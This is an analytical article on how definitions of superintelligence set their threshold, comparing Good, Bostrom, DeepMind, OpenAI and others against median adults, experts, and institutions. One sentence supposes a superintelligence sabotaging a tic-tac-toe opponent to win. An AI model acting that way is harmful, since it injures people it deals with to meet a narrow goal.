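# Definitions of superintelligence: how the threshold is set against individual humans and human institutions

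## What a definition of superintelligence has to specify

Superintelligence means, roughly, intelligence far above the human level. Most writers use the word for a possible machine that would outdo people at nearly every kind of mental work, also called artificial superintelligence or ASI. Forecasters predict when it will arrive and lawmakers try to regulate it, but they disagree about which humans the machine has to beat, at which tasks, by how much and under what conditions. In US federal documents, the term can also mean AI in general, because an executive order of September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for it, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

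### Good's machine and Bostrom's two definitions

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave an early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, calling a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the first machine was docile enough to explain how to control it.

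Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, but his argument for an intelligence explosion requires only that a machine be better than people at designing machines. A machine that surpassed every engineer at this but wrote poor poetry could set off the explosion without meeting his definition.

Good's definition sets no limit on what an ultraintelligent machine may cost to build or run, although he considered both its cost and its value. He thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human intellect could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. Starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, he valued the ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative.

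Writers were using the word "superintelligence" by the 1990s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he named were social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community. He wrote that they can do things no individual can, but that they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

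In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tentatively redefined a superintelligence as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to augment human intellect, quotes this as the standard definition. Like his earlier definition, it leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious, but the two have other differences that are easy to miss, some of them important.

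Bostrom's later definition refers to "humans" rather than the best human brains. Read literally, that could mean average humans, which would lower the bar a long way. Bostrom probably did not intend this, because thirty pages later he restates the idea as intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds". But the restatement also requires superiority in only "many very general" domains, rather than virtually all of them, so two people can quote the same book accurately and hold a machine to different standards.

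The later definition also drops the list of fields, and with it the requirement of wisdom. Bostrom imagines an enormous, superbly coordinated organisation that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology but fails to guard against its own destruction. He says it would count as a superintelligence if it were capable enough. In 1998 he had ruled out organisations as the wrong sort of thing to be superintelligent, but by 2014 he excluded existing firms and countries only because they were not capable enough.

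### Narrow and general systems

Machines have long beaten people at particular mental tasks, as pocket calculators do at arithmetic. Good wrote in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of ultraintelligence, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do almost nothing else.

The definitions require generality. Bostrom's 2014 book excludes the chess program Deep Fritz because it is smart only at chess. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, excludes two of the company's own systems for the same reason: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. As *AI as IA* points out, Bostrom did allow for superintelligence within one domain, but he wanted the restriction stated. An "engineering superintelligence" would vastly outperform the best human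 minds at engineering, but not necessarily at other things, such as diplomacy.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a general system at about the human level, but authors also set this level differently. Genewein and colleagues set it at the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines an AGI as a system able to learn and do nearly any mental task that a human can. The second threshold is far higher if "a human" includes number theorists and patent lawyers, because the median person can do neither job.

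A definition of superintelligence has to specify how wide a range of tasks a system must be superhuman at, because AI does not advance evenly from narrow to general to superintelligent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* describes current models as having a "jagged" profile across ten cognitive domains, strong in mathematics, general knowledge, reading and writing, and weak in long-term memory storage and speed. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks on the day it arrives, since today's models already are, but it would still not be superhuman at everything.

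### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

A machine can be better than a person in more than one way, and Bostrom's book separates three forms.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is an emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom had called this "weak superintelligence" in 1998, because such a mind is no smarter than the brain it copies.

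Bostrom's 2014 wording covers everything "a human intellect" can do, but doesn't specify whose intellect. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, paraphrases this as what a *typical* human mind can do. A typical mind running a million times faster might never find a proof that a great mathematician finds in a month, or it might find it within hours. Nobody has observed a human mind at anything like that speed.

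A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, as the EA Forum quotes the book. Its advantage comes from numbers and organisation. Bostrom illustrates it with MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Increasing the real world's population by half would fall far short. A collective is good at work that divides into parts which different members can do and check separately, such as building a spacecraft. It is much less good at work that does not divide, and Bostrom doubts that an office full of hack writers could produce *In Search of Lost Time*.

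The general definition of superintelligence mentions only humans or human minds, but Bostrom changes the comparator without much notice when he defines collective superintelligence. He counts firms, countries and humankind as a whole as "cognitive systems", so a collective superintelligence has to outperform all of them.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom suggests by analogy that its intelligence would be at least as superior to ours as ours is to that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. The analogy conveys the size of the gap he has in mind but provides no way to measure it, and Bostrom admits that people have no experience of differences in quality above the top of the human range. This form is the hardest to define because there is no agreed unit for quality, whereas a speed advantage can be timed and a collective advantage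 can be measured by output.

### The five choices

Whoever defines superintelligence makes five choices, either openly or by leaving them to the reader.

- The *comparator* is the person, group or institution whose performance the system has to exceed. Candidates run from the median adult, through the best specialist in each field, to the large groups of human experts that Genewein and colleagues use.
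- The *domains* are the families of tasks on which the comparison takes place, such as mathematics, persuasion or software engineering. "All", "virtually all" and "many" are different answers, and a phrase like "of interest" raises the question of whose interest.
- The *margin* is how far above the comparator the system has to be. Authors drop it easily. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* requires an ASI only to "surpass" human beings in virtually all domains, with no "greatly", and adds that it can potentially set its own goals, which is not a level of ability at all.
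- The *conditions* are the time, money, copies and tools that each side may use.
- The *evidence* is whatever would settle that a system has passed: test scores, a contest, years of results in the world, or the judgement of experts.

The first four together make up the *threshold*, and the fifth is how anyone would find out that a system had crossed it.

Conditions get the least attention of the five, but they can change whether a system counts as superintelligent. A single run of a program may do worse than a good scientist while ten thousand runs working together outperform the scientist's whole department, so a definition has to specify whether those runs count as one system. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good wrote that once machines were in close enough contact, counting them as one or as many would be "a matter of definition". A definition also has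 to specify which tools the humans may use. People perform better with better textbooks and software, so any threshold relative to humans moves over time. Genewein and colleagues describe the absurd extreme, in which humans match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task. No machine could ever pass if the definition allowed this.

The table fills in the five choices for the three general definitions.

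| | Good, 1965 | Bostrom, 1998 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Any individual, "however clever" | The best human brains | "Humans"; later in the book, the best current human minds |
| Domains | All intellectual activities | Practically every field | Virtually all "of interest"; later, many very general ones |
| Margin | "Far surpass" | "Much smarter" | "Greatly exceeds" |
| Conditions | Blank | Blank | Blank |
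| Evidence | Blank | Blank | Blank |

The bottom two rows are empty, and the margin row contains only adverbs. If a machine solved problems that no living mathematician can solve, but took a year and a billion dollars of computing for each one, we could not tell from any of the three definitions whether it had far surpassed the mathematicians. Bostrom's forms of superintelligence supply a little of what is missing. The quality form has a minimum speed, and he defines the collective form relative to early twenty-first-century performance levels, which keeps the human standard fixed.

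The vagueness is partly deliberate. Bostrom writes that he would sooner trust readers to interpret "much faster" sensibly than remove every trace of vagueness. Genewein and colleagues argue that intelligence lies on a continuum, so their report on routes from AGI to ASI needs a large gap between the two but no exact line. This seems right for their purposes. A machine immensely more capable than humanity would clear every threshold anyone has proposed, so when the question is what such a machine might do, it hardly matters which threshold the author had in mind. The vagueness becomes a problem for systems near the threshold, which are the ones that forecasters and regulators have to deal with.

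### How a definition moves a date

Two forecasts of human-level AI in Bostrom's book are hard to compare because they define it differently. Bostrom reports polls from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave even odds that, by 2040, a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Next to them he sets the forecast of Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher, who gave even odds for 2050. Nilsson was forecasting AI that could do around 80% of jobs as well as people or better, a definition that Bostrom gives only in an endnote, while "most" in the polls could mean 51%. Some of the ten-year gap may be a real disagreement about how fast AI would progress, and some may come from the different thresholds, but the dates alone don't show how much comes from each.

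Superintelligence leaves more room for this, because defining it takes more choices and fewer of them have been settled. Two forecasters could agree about everything that will happen and still give dates eight years apart. Suppose both expect an AI system in 2029 that clearly beats the best individual specialist in nearly every field when each side has a week per task. Both also expect that no system will outperform the largest companies and research fields, working for years, until 2037. The first forecaster takes the comparator from Bostrom's 1998 paper and answers 2029. The second thinks the word should mean more than any human organisation can manage, and answers 2037.

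Conversely, someone who expects slow progress and sets a low bar may name the same year as someone who expects fast progress and sets a high one, so the two would appear to agree in a survey. In both cases, most of the confusion comes from differences in whom or what the AI is compared with. Even "the best human" is open to dispute, since the best chess player, the best surgeon and the best novelist are three different people.

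## Setting the bar against individual humans

The higher the bar, the harder it is to test whether an AI system has cleared it. Thousands of ordinary adults can take the same test as the system, but only one person is the best living number theorist, and that person may decline to take part. Definitions of superintelligence need a high bar, so anyone writing one has to decide how much certainty to give up for a stronger claim.

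### The median adult

Authors mostly use the median adult to define AGI rather than superintelligence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, separates "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do, from "full AGI", which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He puts superintelligence above both. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, Legg's proposed test requires a system to pass all the typical tasks, after which teams with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point.

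The median is easy to measure because a researcher can recruit a few thousand ordinary people, and a few exceptional scores will barely change it. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose this approach for ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition. People and the AI system would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, and the system's result on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

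It is difficult to decide whose median to use. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have at least finished high school, because real work draws on knowledge from formal education. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want the whole population of the world. Their scale measures how rare success is. With a base of ten, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, and one that one in a hundred could answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so they have a language model estimate how everyone would have done from the results of people who took a test. They found low errors when they tried their best method on subgroups with known scores, but it is still odd to have a language model estimate the human side of a comparison between humans and AI.

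Beating the median adult is almost no evidence of skill at specialist work. Most adults cannot read a brain scan, so a system that reads scans badly would still beat the median.

### Trained experts and the percentile ladder

Restricting the comparison to people who have the skill removes this problem. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known scale that does this. A 2025 revision renamed the scale's fourth level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

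| Level | Minimum performance | Example in a narrow domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
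| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish |

A general system at Level 2 is a "Competent AGI", the level that Genewein and colleagues adopt as their definition of AGI. A general system at Level 5 is an artificial superintelligence. To qualify for a level, a general system has to reach it on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues do not set a percentage, but they expect it to be very high, though probably below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, still uses these levels, and reports Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's criticism that the scheme treats every system as either narrow or general.

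Percentiles "of skilled adults" depend heavily on who counts as skilled. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, which is still a very broad group. They break their own rule when they rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. They should have compared it with people who can draw, and the rating might have been lower against working illustrators.

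OpenAI's GPT-4 became famous for scoring at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. A later re-examination, reported in the newsletter One Useful Thing, put it at the 69th percentile overall and the 48th among people who passed. On Morris and colleagues' scale, the 90th percentile counts as Expert, while the 48th falls just short of Competent.

Experts also make mistakes, so when their judgements are the only answer key, a better system loses marks whenever it is right and they are wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) describes a way to avoid this problem. People who were nearly always right would nearly always agree with one another, so the amount they disagree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. How often the system matches their pooled answers sets a lower limit on its own accuracy. If the system's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit by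 enough to rule out chance, the system beats the average annotator. It may still do worse than the best one. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of such claims about language understanding, recommends publishing every annotator's answers so that readers can work out the best and worst scores.

A definition can require expert performance on every task rather than most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defends this as a coherent bar even for systems with very uneven abilities, since a system that fails at any task has not reached it. But progress towards the bar is hard to judge. A system that beats people in 80% of domains may be close to it or far from it, depending on the other 20%. Genewein and colleagues remark that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would arguably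 already be a form of superintelligence, between AGI and ASI as they define them. That seems right because no human is an expert at everything.

### The best person alive

Chess ratings identify the best living player, but most fields have no equivalent, and testing a sample of people is unlikely to find the best. A random sample of 1,000 people has about one chance in 80,000 of including any of the world's top hundred at a given skill. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest human score on every faculty, but found it difficult to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum. As more people take a test, the sample's median stabilizes, while its maximum can keep rising. It is easy to confuse the maximum with a high percentile. Burnell and colleagues describe their strongest hypothetical system as being at the 99th percentile in the text, but as beating the sample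 maximum in the caption to its illustration.

Testing a system against the best person in a field therefore depends on championships, prizes or rankings that have already identified that person. This works for chess and reasonably well for mathematics. For negotiation or teaching, a tester has to rely mostly on reputation.

Setting the bar at a named champion still leaves open how often the machine has to win. Deep Blue and AlphaGo both defeated world-class champions, but Morris and colleagues put them at Level 4, below Stockfish, without explaining why. One possible reason is that each lost a game in the match it won, Deep Blue to Garry Kasparov in 1997 and AlphaGo to Lee Sedol in 2016.

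The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a scale that has a place for such cases. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, ranks performance within a domain as follows:

- *Subhuman*: worse than most humans.
- *Par-human*: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
- *Weakly superhuman*: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
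- *Strongly superhuman*: better than all humans by a significant margin.
- *Optimal*: impossible to improve on.

A superintelligence must be strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. This is stricter than Level 5, which sets no margin over humans and covers only most tasks.

The definition includes "optimal" because of games like tic-tac-toe. Two players who make no mistakes always draw, and many children can play without mistakes. If a superintelligence had to be better than all humans in every domain, tic-tac-toe alone would disqualify every possible machine. Allowing optimal play as an alternative fixes this. The same difficulty arises with any test on which people can already get a perfect score. Yudkowsky adds that the fix depends on what counts as part of the domain. A superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its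 opponent, and it could be far better at sabotage than any human.

"Optimal" is a hard threshold to apply because for most tasks nobody knows what the best possible performance is. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, uses a definition that doesn't require knowing this. It calls a general system superhuman if it outperforms the human player in at least one game, is never outperformed, and never plays in a way that experts would judge below average. A system that only draws at tic-tac-toe can therefore still qualify. But the bar is low, because a machine that beat people at chess and only equalled them at everything else would pass.

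Arbital also has a test that needs no scores. A superintelligence cannot know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun, but no human should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low, because it would already have accounted for any reason the human could give. Similarly, if a person can find a plan that would serve the system's goals better than the one it is predicted to follow, that is strong evidence against the prediction. One demonstrated blind spot would be enough to reject a candidate, but failing to find one is weak evidence of superintelligence unless capable people have looked hard. For estimates, Arbital extends the requirement to "every human and human group".

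### Every human at once

"Better than every human" can mean that no single person matches the system at everything, or that no person beats it at anything. The first claim is much weaker, and a system can meet it even if a large part of humanity beats it at some tasks.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties as able to match "almost anyone from the human sample across the entire cognitive space". Suppose that the ten faculties are independent, so that being good at one doesn't make a person more likely to be good at another, and that the percentiles refer to all 8.2 billion people alive. A random person then has a 1% chance of matching the system in a given faculty and a 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, chance of matching it in all ten, so almost certainly nobody alive does. But the chance that a random person beats it in at least one faculty is 1 − 0.99¹⁰,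 or about 9.6%, which comes to about 780 million people.

So the system's maker could truthfully advertise it as better than any human, even though hundreds of millions of people beat it in at least one ability. "Almost anyone" also seems too strong when nearly one person in ten is an exception. Even at the 99.9th percentile in each ability, the system would still trail about 80 million people in at least one. For the expected number to fall below one, it would have to do better in each ability than all but one person in 82 billion, which is ten times the world's population.

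Real abilities are correlated. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) explains that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on all the others. The psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 studies and found in each a general component that accounted for around 40% of the differences between people, sometimes more. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, based on a large British health study, reports correlations between tests of 0.30 to 0.41. If a single general factor links the ten abilities and scores follow a normal curve, correlations in that range change the numbers as follows.

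| | Independent | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive who match the system in all ten | Almost certainly none | About 600 | About 10,000 |
| People who beat it in at least one | 9.6% | About 8% | About 7% |

When abilities are correlated, the same people tend to be talented in many areas. Thousands of people may then match the system in every area, whereas none would if abilities were uncorrelated. In that case, the claim that no single person matches the system is false. The number of people who beat it in at least one area barely falls and is still more than half a billion.

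The psychologist Gilles Gignac, in *The number of exceptional people*, found a similar effect when he simulated intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability with realistic correlations. ZME Science reported that about 85 simulated people per million were at least two standard deviations above average in all three. If the traits were independent, the figure would be about 12.

The figures of 600 and 10,000 are rough. Nearly everyone included in them would have a general factor around four or five standard deviations above average, where there is very little data to test whether the normal curve holds. There is also evidence that abilities correlate less strongly among people who score well. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, grouped by verbal reasoning score. A common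 component explained 43.6% of the variation in seven other tests among the low scorers, but only 36.2% among the high scorers. Weaker correlations at the top would tend to make all-round equals rarer than the table suggests.

Definitions of superintelligence usually require the stronger standard, that no human beats the system at any ability that matters. Testing this would mean comparing the system with the best person at each ability, who may be a different person each time. In a decathlon, the equivalent would be one athlete competing against the world record holder in each of the ten events. No decathlete has ever been good enough to go unbeaten in such a contest, nor has any person had a comparable range of mental abilities.

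So the bar is already partly collective, even when a definition mentions only individuals. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) deliberately avoids this by setting its standard for AGI at one well-educated adult and expressly ruling out a "superhuman aggregate" of what all such adults know and can do. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing against building AGI and superintelligence, instead describes full AGI as the most capable people combined ("Wrap them all into one"), and reserves superintelligence for feats beyond any human or collection of humans. A system that only outdid the best specialist at nearly everything would be a superintelligence under Morris and colleagues' definition, but might be only a full AGI under the essay's.

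The composite is still weaker than a real team could be, because its members take turns and never confer. Ten specialists working together can divide up a problem and catch one another's mistakes.

### Whether "human" names a fixed point

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that comparisons with humans cannot ground a definition, because people differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. There is also no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities, and no fixed budget of time and resources. Majumdar therefore calls "human-level" "a sociological comparison" with no definite reference point. The paper is about AGI, but definitions of superintelligence rely on the same term.

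The objection is strongest against the low bars. Medians and percentiles move whenever the population changes, as GPT-4's bar exam result did. A claim to beat every living person at some task is less vulnerable, because it covers the whole range of human performance instead of picking a point within it. It still depends on the tools and time people are given, since the best mathematician alive can do more with a computer and a year than with a pencil and an afternoon.

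A definition can answer this objection by naming a population, a date and the tools allowed. Burnell and colleagues name a population and give both sides the same tools. Genewein and colleagues give the humans the technology and textbooks of 2010, which stops the bar from rising as people get better equipment. Morris and colleagues leave open which tools to allow and suggest that the choice may depend on the task. For example, they would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids. Majumdar's own remedy is similar. A claim must state the tasks, how often each comes up, the measure of performance and the resources allowed, and without these it is undefined rather than false.

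Human intelligence could still serve as a yardstick for superintelligence even though it varies from person to person, since other units of measurement are also based on convention or on things that vary. Romero and colleagues point out that the metre began as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and that people chose it by agreement. Engineers still use horsepower, although horses differ in strength about as much as people differ in intelligence.

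Definitions of superintelligence have no such agreement behind them yet, and a threshold tied to a fixed date also becomes outdated. By 2040, a system might easily outperform anyone using 2010 tools but still lose to a person using 2040 tools.

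## Setting the bar against firms, research fields and other institutions

People solve most of their hardest problems in organisations. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the example of Boeing, which can probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. A machine could therefore outdo every individual aircraft engineer and still design worse airliners than Boeing does. If "superintelligence" is meant to imply that people can no longer compete, its definition has to compare the machine with people working together as well as with individuals.

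The machine's side of the comparison may not be a single mind either. A company that has trained an AI model can run as many copies as its computers allow, all with the same knowledge and memories. Genewein and colleagues add that copies can share what they learn much faster than people can teach one another. They estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, about ten billion copies could run for every one that can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. It seems unfair to match a million copies against one person, and hard to say where one system ends and the next begins. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing a single ASI to consist of millions of copies and setting the human bar correspondingly high.

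### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as an artificial general intelligence with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity. Superhuman here means exceeding the performance of large collectives of human experts, whereas Morris and colleagues' Level 5 requires a system only to outperform individuals. They explain in a footnote that a collective's performance is the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the whole human population, could hypothetically achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". This matters because some groups do worse than their best member. In chess, for example, the collective could have the world champion play alone.

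The report sets the bar at tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem, with the technology, education and textbooks of 2010. Such a group is roughly the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI has to outperform groups like this reliably and in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

Suppose the group has 30,000 members. Over ten years they put 300,000 person-years into one problem, the equivalent of 7,500 forty-year careers. The system has to do better within a year.

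Copies alone could supply that much work. A person works around 2,000 hours a year and a computer can run for all 8,760, so about 68,000 copies, each thinking as well and as fast as a human expert, could do 300,000 person-years of work in one year. But extra copies do not help when each step depends on the result of the last. A copy thinking at human speed does only 4.4 years of human work in a year, so to finish ten years of such steps in one year, the system would have to think more than twice as fast as people.

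The tenfold speed-up cannot apply to everything people do. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, whoever runs it. "Virtually all" allows some exceptions, but a definition meant for practical use would be better if it counted only the time spent thinking.

Giving the human side so many resources also makes draws more common. With ten years to prepare, 30,000 experts would get full marks on almost any existing exam, so no system could beat them. The comparison is informative mainly for problems that a whole research field would still not fully solve, such as curing most cancers. The human side gets a separate group and a separate ten years for each problem. Genewein and colleagues do not specify whether the system has to work on many problems at once.

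The 2010 date is meant to stop the human side from building an ASI and handing it the problem. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years would be too short to build one with 2010 technology. There is some historical evidence for this, since AI researchers started with 2010 technology, got better chips every year, and had not built an ASI by 2020, though they were not one well-coordinated group with that single aim.

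Nobody can assemble this group, so any verdict would depend on an estimate of what it could have done. The record of a real research field between 2000 and 2010 is a possible substitute. But the AI would probably have been trained on the field's results, which would invalidate the comparison for any problem the field had solved.

### The "human obsolescence" alternative

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system would count as an ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as it did together with a large group of people. The definition needs no cut-off date, since the people may use the system itself, which is presumably the best tool they have.

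The test comes close to requiring that the system beat the group, though it doesn't do so directly. People could always ignore the system and do the work themselves, so with sensible management the joint result should never be worse than theirs alone. A system that only equalled the group would usually gain from the group's help, so one that gains nothing has to be so far ahead that people have nothing to add. Chess programs may be near this point. In a comment on *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an article from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, one reader says that even a grandmaster with hours to think should not expect to improve on a modern program's moves.

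Genewein and colleagues rejected the alternative for two reasons. It sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, because people might keep using AI to extend their own abilities long after systems had met the main definition. It also makes it easy to overlook that people would still have a role. Even if they could add no thinking of their own, they would be needed to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

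The second reason is mostly an objection to the name, which a different name would fix. The first is a better reason for a report about the path from AGI to ASI. Under the alternative, a system could outperform every company on Earth for years without qualifying, because a few thousand people could still improve its work slightly. But the alternative might be more useful for someone deciding whether human experts are still worth employing.

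### OpenAI's corporation standard and its later wording

Three years before Google DeepMind's report, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) described superintelligence as future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The post also includes a forecast that gives a more concrete standard. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote it, thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would be more skilled than experts in most fields and "carry out as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations".

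The first half of this sets a standard of skill against individual experts, but the second half is about quantity, which is an odd measure of intelligence. The largest corporation by revenue in 2023 was Walmart, which had about two million employees, most of them in shops and warehouses. AI systems could match the output of a huge company by doing an enormous amount of routine work that a competent clerk could do. A system that solved one problem a year that had defeated an entire research field might produce very little by comparison. This second system would come much closer to meeting Genewein and colleagues' bar, although it would still have to do as well in virtually every other domain.

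OpenAI only requires AI to match the corporation's level of activity and to have expert skill in "most" domains, rather than virtually all. If "today's" means 2023, the corporation is at least a fixed standard, much like a research field with 2010 technology.

Altman later compared the system with an individual again. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes his "candidate definition" from a podcast. A system would be superintelligent when it could do a better job as US president, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory "than any person can even with the assistance of AI". The system would have to run the institution rather than replace it. It would presumably have the same civil servants or employees as a human leader, so it could meet the definition without being able to do most of their jobs.

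Letting the human president use AI causes a difficulty, because a president who can consult the system itself and follows all its advice will make the same decisions and do the job equally well. The system can do better only if the human is limited to weaker AI, or if people overrule its advice or are too slow to use it. OpenAI's policy recommendations of April 2026 use a similar standard, AI that outperforms the smartest people even when they have AI to help them.

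OpenAI's most recent statement compares AI with "people" in general. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but did not set a first limit. Perplexity could hardly show whether a model had become more capable than a company, because companies are not measured by how well they predict text.

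Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as human abilities grow, whereas Genewein and colleagues' definition fixes the human standard at its 2010 level. Each choice suits its purpose. Altman and Brockman want people to stay in control, so the first threshold would depend on whether people at the time, with whatever tools they have, can still monitor what the models do. Genewein and colleagues want to describe a stage of technology, which is hard to do if the standard keeps rising.

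Another comment under AI Impacts' article suggests comparing AI with a large scientific institute, a national state, and all human science of the last hundred years. The institute is close in size to Genewein and colleagues' group, and the other two are larger. The commenter suggests the institute because an AI would probably need at least that level to improve itself. The commenter also thinks that an AI might have to work 10 to 100 times faster than all of science, doing a century's research in one to ten years, before it could really influence human life.

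### Whether institutions are superintelligent already

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in a talk in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences because they "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own". His example is Kaizen, a Japanese system of factory management introduced after the Second World War. Managers gave line workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which made them better at improving their own steps.

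Kaizen shows that good organisation can make people more capable, but it is weak evidence for an intelligence far above theirs, because one worker or a few could have thought of each improvement. Having capabilities that no member has alone is also a very low bar. AI Impacts points out that ten therapists meet it by seeing ten times as many patients as one, even though none of the sessions are better.

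Unlike the other authors, Weyl thinks intelligence depends more on whether a system monitors its own functioning and responds to new information by an internal logic than on whether it completes tasks as a human would. By this standard, a well-run parliament may be more intelligent than a program that outscores its members on every test. Weyl's claim is coherent, but it does not help determine whether the parliament would outperform the program, which a threshold has to settle.

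People often extend the argument by suggesting that companies may be the real danger. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that runaway capitalism is a greater danger than AI, since both pursue one goal and ignore everything else that people value. The blogger Scott Alexander accepted part of this in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He put corporations and future superintelligences in one category, "non-human optimizers", along with evolution. Evolution has produced eyes and brains, but it takes many generations to do anything and cannot plan ahead, so belonging to this category is little evidence of how capable something is.

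*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* makes a stronger case for organisations. They have preferences that economists can model, and considerable power to satisfy them. The post reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that organisations are less versatile than humans. A defender could answer that a rich company can hire a novelist, a surgeon and a number theorist. Hiring could give the company any range of human skills, but its novel would be only as good as its novelist could write. Real companies also do not hire this way, so Boeing, for example, would probably be bad at staging an opera.

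The main argument against calling firms superintelligent is that they can do more thinking than one person, across more subjects, but no single thought is much deeper. Arbital imagines a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. It could find its best player, but it would probably not play far above that person's level, and would lose to the world champion. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team of internet users from around the world, who voted on their moves. That is only one game, and a vote among strangers is a poor way to organise a chess team. Arbital suggests that corporate strategy is probably more like Go than like aircraft design, so firms are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee.

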